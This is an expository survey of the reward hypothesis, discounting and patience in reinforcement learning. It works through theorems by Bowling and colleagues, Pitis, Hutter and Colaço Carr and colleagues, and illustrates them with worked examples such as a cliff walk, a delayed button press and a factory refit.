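In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies an agent's goal by giving it a number, the reward, after each step. The agent learns to make the sum of its rewards large. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal can be described as maximising the expected value of a sum of rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences it covers. They started from the axioms of expected utility theory, which conflict with patience if the agent has to rank every infinite stream.

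### From lotteries to a score for each stream

A lottery assigns probabilities to finitely many outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern placed four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness and transitivity, in the same sense as for streams.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change how they are ranked.
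- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

They proved that these conditions hold exactly when each outcome has a real-valued utility and the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. Continuity here concerns changes in probability, not the distance between streams, so Diamond's theorem does not apply directly. Basu and Mitra's theorem does, by an inference with three steps:

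1. Let the outcomes be all infinite streams of zeros and ones. A stream that is certain to occur is also a lottery, so every stream has a real-valued utility, higher for better streams.
2. These utilities form a ranking function.
3. No ranking function for these streams satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. The agent must therefore fail to value some improvement or care when some rewards arrive.

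Step 1 is valid even though there are uncountably many streams, because each lottery involves only finitely many of them. Step 2 does not depend on the agent's attitude to risk, so any theory that gives each stream a real number leads to the same conflict.

The weakest point in applying the theorems to these agents is the assumption that the agent has to rank every stream. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0. An agent whose choices may depend on the date can produce any stream of zeros and ones, but it doesn't need to rank them all to see that it should always choose the action that gives 1. If the agent only has to rank a countable list of streams, a utility function can satisfy all the theorems' conditions.

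An agent that must rank every stream could give up continuity. Suppose it applies the overtaking criterion to the expected reward in each period. A lottery that gives (1, 1, 1, …) with probability p, and (0, 0, 0, …) otherwise, has an expected reward of p in every period. If p is above zero, the total eventually exceeds 1 and keeps growing, so the agent prefers the lottery to a certain (1, 0, 0, …). If p is zero, it prefers the certain stream, so no value of p makes the two equally good. The agent would also give up a certain reward of a million for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a reward of 1 in every period, which is a good reason to hesitate before dropping continuity.

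The overtaking criterion also violates completeness. Bowling and colleagues point out that Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962, and Melvin Hausner developed one without continuity in 1953. An agent could keep completeness by using hyperreal utilities, but nobody could specify the ultrafilter these utilities require.

### Ranking only finite histories

Bowling and colleagues avoid the conflict by applying the axioms only to finite histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because the agent has finitely many possible observations and actions, there are only countably many finite histories, whereas Basu and Mitra's proof needs uncountably many streams. The sum of rewards gives every finite history a score that rises when any reward rises and does not depend on the order of the rewards.

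The four axioms alone make the reward hypothesis trivially true, because the reward for each step can be defined as the change in utility from that step. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, which the agent may not be able to remember. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which makes the reward depend only on the latest observation and action.

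Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the history A with t added in front. The axiom requires the agent's preference between t·A and t·B to be γ(t) times as strong as its preference between A and B, where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. It expresses this as indifference between two lotteries:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise.

If B is the empty history, with a utility of zero, the indifference becomes

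u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

where r(t) is the utility of the step on its own. Applying this formula repeatedly gives a discounted sum, in which the discount factor may differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when utility has this form.

An agent with a discount factor of 1 must be indifferent about which of two equally likely histories is delayed by a step, even if one history is much better. Suppose one history is worth 10, the other 3, and the step itself 2. The expected utility is 7.5 whichever history is delayed. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is 7 if the better history is delayed and 7.35 if the worse one is.

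This covers finite histories, but an agent that may run forever also has to compare policies. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, for every large enough n, its lottery over the first n steps is at least as good as the other's. With a discount factor of 1, this is Gale's catching-up form of overtaking, applied to expected rewards. The ranking of policies can therefore be incomplete even though the ranking of histories is complete. In Jonsson's example of a prompt and a delayed stream, the agent cannot rank its two choices when c is between 0 and 2.

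The reward hypothesis still holds because Bowling and colleagues use the same rule to compare policies by preference and by reward, so both comparisons leave the same pairs unranked. They describe the rule as one simple way to handle infinite sequences, not the only one. They show that it favours the policy with the higher long-run average or, if the averages are equal, the one with the higher bias. Their definition of bias requires the running total of each reward minus the long-run average to converge. For the prompt stream, this total alternates between 1 and 0, so their result about bias does not apply.

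An agent that adds up its rewards without discounting can still have an impatient goal. Bowling and colleagues allow a designer who supplies the rewards to discount them before the agent receives them. We can tell whether such an agent is impartial about time only if we know how the designer calculated the rewards.

### Impatience as an axiom

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to "prospects", which are pairs of a starting state and a policy. A prospect covers the whole infinite future, so he cannot avoid the conflict by considering only finite histories. Instead, he gives up impartiality through an axiom called horizon continuity. If an agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility of this plan must approach the utility of following the first policy forever as n grows.

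Pitis describes horizon continuity as a mild version of impatience, but it conflicts with the combination of finite anonymity and strong Pareto. Suppose an agent can press a button once, at any step, for a reward of 1. As in the earlier argument about postponing a single reward, finite anonymity and horizon continuity make never pressing it as good as pressing it now, which contradicts strong Pareto. The conflict does not arise if the task is certain to end, and Pitis notes that undiscounted tasks of this kind satisfy his axioms.

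His axioms do not imply a constant discount factor. In his main example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back. The designer values staying on the high path forever at 50 and staying on the middle path forever at 0. She also values four plans that end on the low path:

| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| From the high path, jump down at once, then again | 70 |
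| Stay on the high path for one step, then do the same | 60 |
| From the middle path, jump down at once | 80 |
| Stay on the middle path for one step, then jump down | 70 |

With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the reward for each step must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 on the high path and 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 on the middle path. Staying on the high path forever is then worth −30 and staying on the middle path forever is worth −20, which reverses the designer's order. Pitis fits all six values by letting the discount factor depend on the state and action. Each step then has a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5 on the high path, and a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.875 on the middle path.

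The factor can even exceed 1 for some actions. Suppose it is 1.2 on the high path, but the agent slips to the middle path half the time and then jumps down, which is worth 80. The utility U of trying to stay on the high path satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(½U + ½ × 80), so U is 182.5. U is finite because the chance of still being on the high path halves with each step.

Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had earlier derived an upper limit of 1 for the factor. They assumed that the agent assigns a utility to every imaginable sequence of states and actions, and that these utilities are bounded. If a step had a factor above 1, adding it repeatedly in front of some sequence would make the utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that an agent need not value sequences that no policy can produce. One could make the same reply to the first step of the inference from Basu and Mitra's theorem, but only when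 the agent's policies produce few enough streams.

### When discounted and average rewards agree

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, proves that discounted and average reward agree in the long run under broad conditions. The theorem covers any stream of bounded rewards, including those from environments in which mistakes are irreversible. The discount weights must never rise and must have a finite total, but they need not fall exponentially.

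Hutter proves that two limits are equal if both exist. One is the average reward over the first m steps as m grows. The other is the discounted value of the future from step k as k grows, scaled so that a constant reward of c has the value c. The discount weights stay the same as the agent moves forward in time, whereas in Frobenius's theorem the discount factor approaches 1.

The long-run average of a stream and the limit of its discounted future value can each exist without the other. The stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …) has a long-run average of ½, but with an exponential discount factor of 0.9, the value of its future alternates between about 0.53 and 0.47. The stream of doubling blocks has no long-run average, but the value of its future converges to ½ if the discount weights fall slowly enough, roughly as 1/(k ln² k).

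Hutter measures how far ahead an agent looks by its effective horizon, the number of steps that contain half of the remaining weight. With an exponential discount factor of 0.95, the horizon is always about 14 steps. With a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)) on step k, the horizon at step k is k steps, so an agent at step 100 looks about 100 steps ahead. Roughly speaking, if the horizon grows at least in proportion to k, any stream with a long-run average also has a limiting discounted value. If it grows at most in proportion to k, any stream with a limiting discounted value also has a long-run average.

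Hutter's theorem concerns two measures of the same stream, not how agents choose between streams, so a discounting agent can be impatient even when the measures agree. In the factory example, an owner with a discount factor of 0.4 never refits and earns 1 in every period. The average and the discounted value of her future are both 1, but both would be 2 in the long run if she refitted.

Weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) make an agent more patient as it ages. At step 1, the agent gives the next step a third as much weight as the current one, and at step 100 it gives the next step 98 per cent as much. Its plans remain consistent because the relative weights of future dates never change. A factory owner with these weights would refit in period 2 or 3, which are equally good. The weights still violate finite anonymity.

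### When waiting is always better

Hutter also gives an example in which patience leads to inaction. An agent receives nothing until it acts, and acting at step k brings a single reward of (k − 1)/k. If its lifespan is m steps, it should wait until step m to act. In the limit as m grows, the agent waits forever and receives nothing.

The problem remains if the reward is permanent. Suppose that pressing a button at step t brings a reward of 1 − 1/(t + 1) in that step and every later one. Pressing at step 9 brings 0.9 per step, and pressing at step 10 brings about 0.909. An agent that waits from step 9 to step 10 loses 0.9 once, but the higher reward makes up for this after 99 steps, and the agent stays ahead from then on. In general, the higher reward makes up for waiting one more step after t(t + 2) steps. The overtaking criterion, average overtaking and the long-run average therefore all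 favour waiting one more step, whatever the current step. But an agent that always waits receives nothing, which is the worst possible result.

This cannot happen in a finite Markov decision problem, which always has a Blackwell-optimal policy. The button problem has infinitely many states because the reward depends on how long the agent has waited. If the offer stopped improving after a million steps, a patient agent would have a best plan, which would be to wait a million steps.

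A discounting agent does press the button, and should do so at the first step t for which (t + 1)² is at least 1/(1 − β). With β = 0.999 this is step 31, for a reward of about 0.97 per step, and with β = 0.99999 it is step 316, for about 0.997. As β approaches 1, the best step gets later without limit, so no policy is Blackwell optimal. Each of these agents does well by its own standard, but their policies approach the policy of never pressing. An undiscounted agent with a constant chance of being shut down at each step would also press eventually, because it would weight each reward by the chance of surviving to receive it.

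A patient agent could instead settle for a plan that is nearly optimal. Pressing at step 99 comes within 0.01 of the highest long-run average reward that any plan can approach. No plan is nearly optimal if the agent compares total reward, because pressing later eventually produces a lead larger than any given amount. The agent must also keep to its chosen step, because waiting will again look better if it reconsiders when that step arrives.

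### How the criteria affect an agent's conduct

The table shows how differently the criteria can guide an agent. It compares a reward of 0 in every step with two other options, which are gaining 1,000 now but losing 0.01 in every later step, and losing 1,000 once with no later effects. It also shows the effect of delaying by one step either a single reward or a permanent improvement that requires no loss of reward.

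| What the agent maximises | 1,000 now, then −0.01 forever | Single loss of 1,000 | Putting off a single reward | Putting off a permanent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum with β = 0.99 | Accepts | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| Long-run average | Refuses | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Overtaking or average overtaking | Refuses | Avoids | Indifferent | Avoids |
| Blackwell optimality | Refuses | Avoids | Avoids, by a vanishing margin | Avoids |

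The discounted value of taking the 1,000 is 1,000 − 0.01β/(1 − β). With β = 0.99, the endless losses subtract only 0.99, so the agent accepts. It refuses only if β exceeds 100,000/100,001, or about 0.99999. Even an agent with this factor isn't especially patient if its steps are short. If it acts once a second, the weight it gives a reward halves with about every 19 hours of delay. Pitis notes that discount factors depend on how finely time is divided, and that small changes to them can matter. Raising a factor from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by 11 per cent.

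Discounting also makes an agent neglect large harms that are far in the future. An agent with β = 0.99 would cause a loss of 1,000 that occurs 1,000 steps from now in return for an immediate reward of 0.05. Under the overtaking criterion, the loss counts in full whenever it occurs.

An agent that maximises the long-run average gives weight to endless harm, but a designer can't rely on it to avoid a single accident that has no lasting effect on its rewards. It may also put off a permanent improvement forever, as in the factory example.

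The overtaking criterion avoids these failures, but an agent that uses it can lose a lot by misjudging a permanent effect. Suppose the agent accepts a loss of 1,000 now because it expects to gain 0.01 in every later step. If it actually loses 0.01 in each of those steps, it never recovers the 1,000 and its losses keep growing.

Whether the agent should refuse also depends on how long it runs. If it takes 1,000 now and loses 0.01 at each later step, it stays ahead until 100,000 steps have passed. If its designer shuts it down after 50,000 steps, accepting would have left it 500 better off than refusing. Refusing is therefore right only if the agent, or the effects of its actions, are likely to last long enough.

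### Replacing rewards with pairwise preferences

A more radical proposal, from *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026), is to replace the reward for each outcome with a preference margin for every two combinations of state and action. The designer sets the margin to measure how strongly she prefers the first combination to the second, and it changes sign if the two are swapped. To compare two policies, the agent averages the margins, weighted by how often each combination occurs in the long run under each policy. A policy is optimal if its average margin against every other policy is zero or more.

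Ordinary rewards are a special case, in which each margin is the difference between two rewards. But margins can also express preferences that form a cycle. In one experiment, a simulated walking robot is judged on height, speed and stability. High walking beats fast walking, fast walking beats stable walking, and stable walking beats high walking. No rewards can reproduce this cycle, because each way of walking would need a higher reward than the one it beats. If all three margins are equal, any single way of walking loses to another by that margin, but a policy that spends a third of its time on each ties with all of them.

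Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists in every finite problem that is "unichain", meaning that under any fixed policy the agent ends up in the same set of recurring states wherever it starts. The optimal policy may need to choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Linear programming can find such a policy in polynomial time.

They also tested two versions of a learning algorithm on 13 simulated control tasks that lasted up to 2,048 steps. In 11 tasks, the margins came from ordinary rewards. One version learned clearly faster than an earlier preference-based method in 7 of these tasks and clearly slower in 1. It also learned faster in both tasks with cyclic preferences. These results support the algorithm as a way of learning from comparisons, but they don't show how it would handle an endless future.

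Basu and Mitra's theorem doesn't apply to this approach, because cyclic preferences can't come from a ranking function. They don't even form a preorder, because they aren't transitive. But giving up transitivity doesn't restore strong Pareto, because the criterion depends only on long-run frequencies. When the margins come from rewards, the criterion is the same as the long-run average, so the agent is again indifferent to a single loss of 1,000. Colaço Carr's 2026 master's thesis studies a discounted version, which would give weight to early steps but make the agent impatient again.

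The unichain condition also excludes many irreversible decisions. The factory problem isn't unichain, because an owner who never refits stays forever in whichever factory she starts in, old or refitted. The existence theorem therefore doesn't cover the problem, even though it has only two states.
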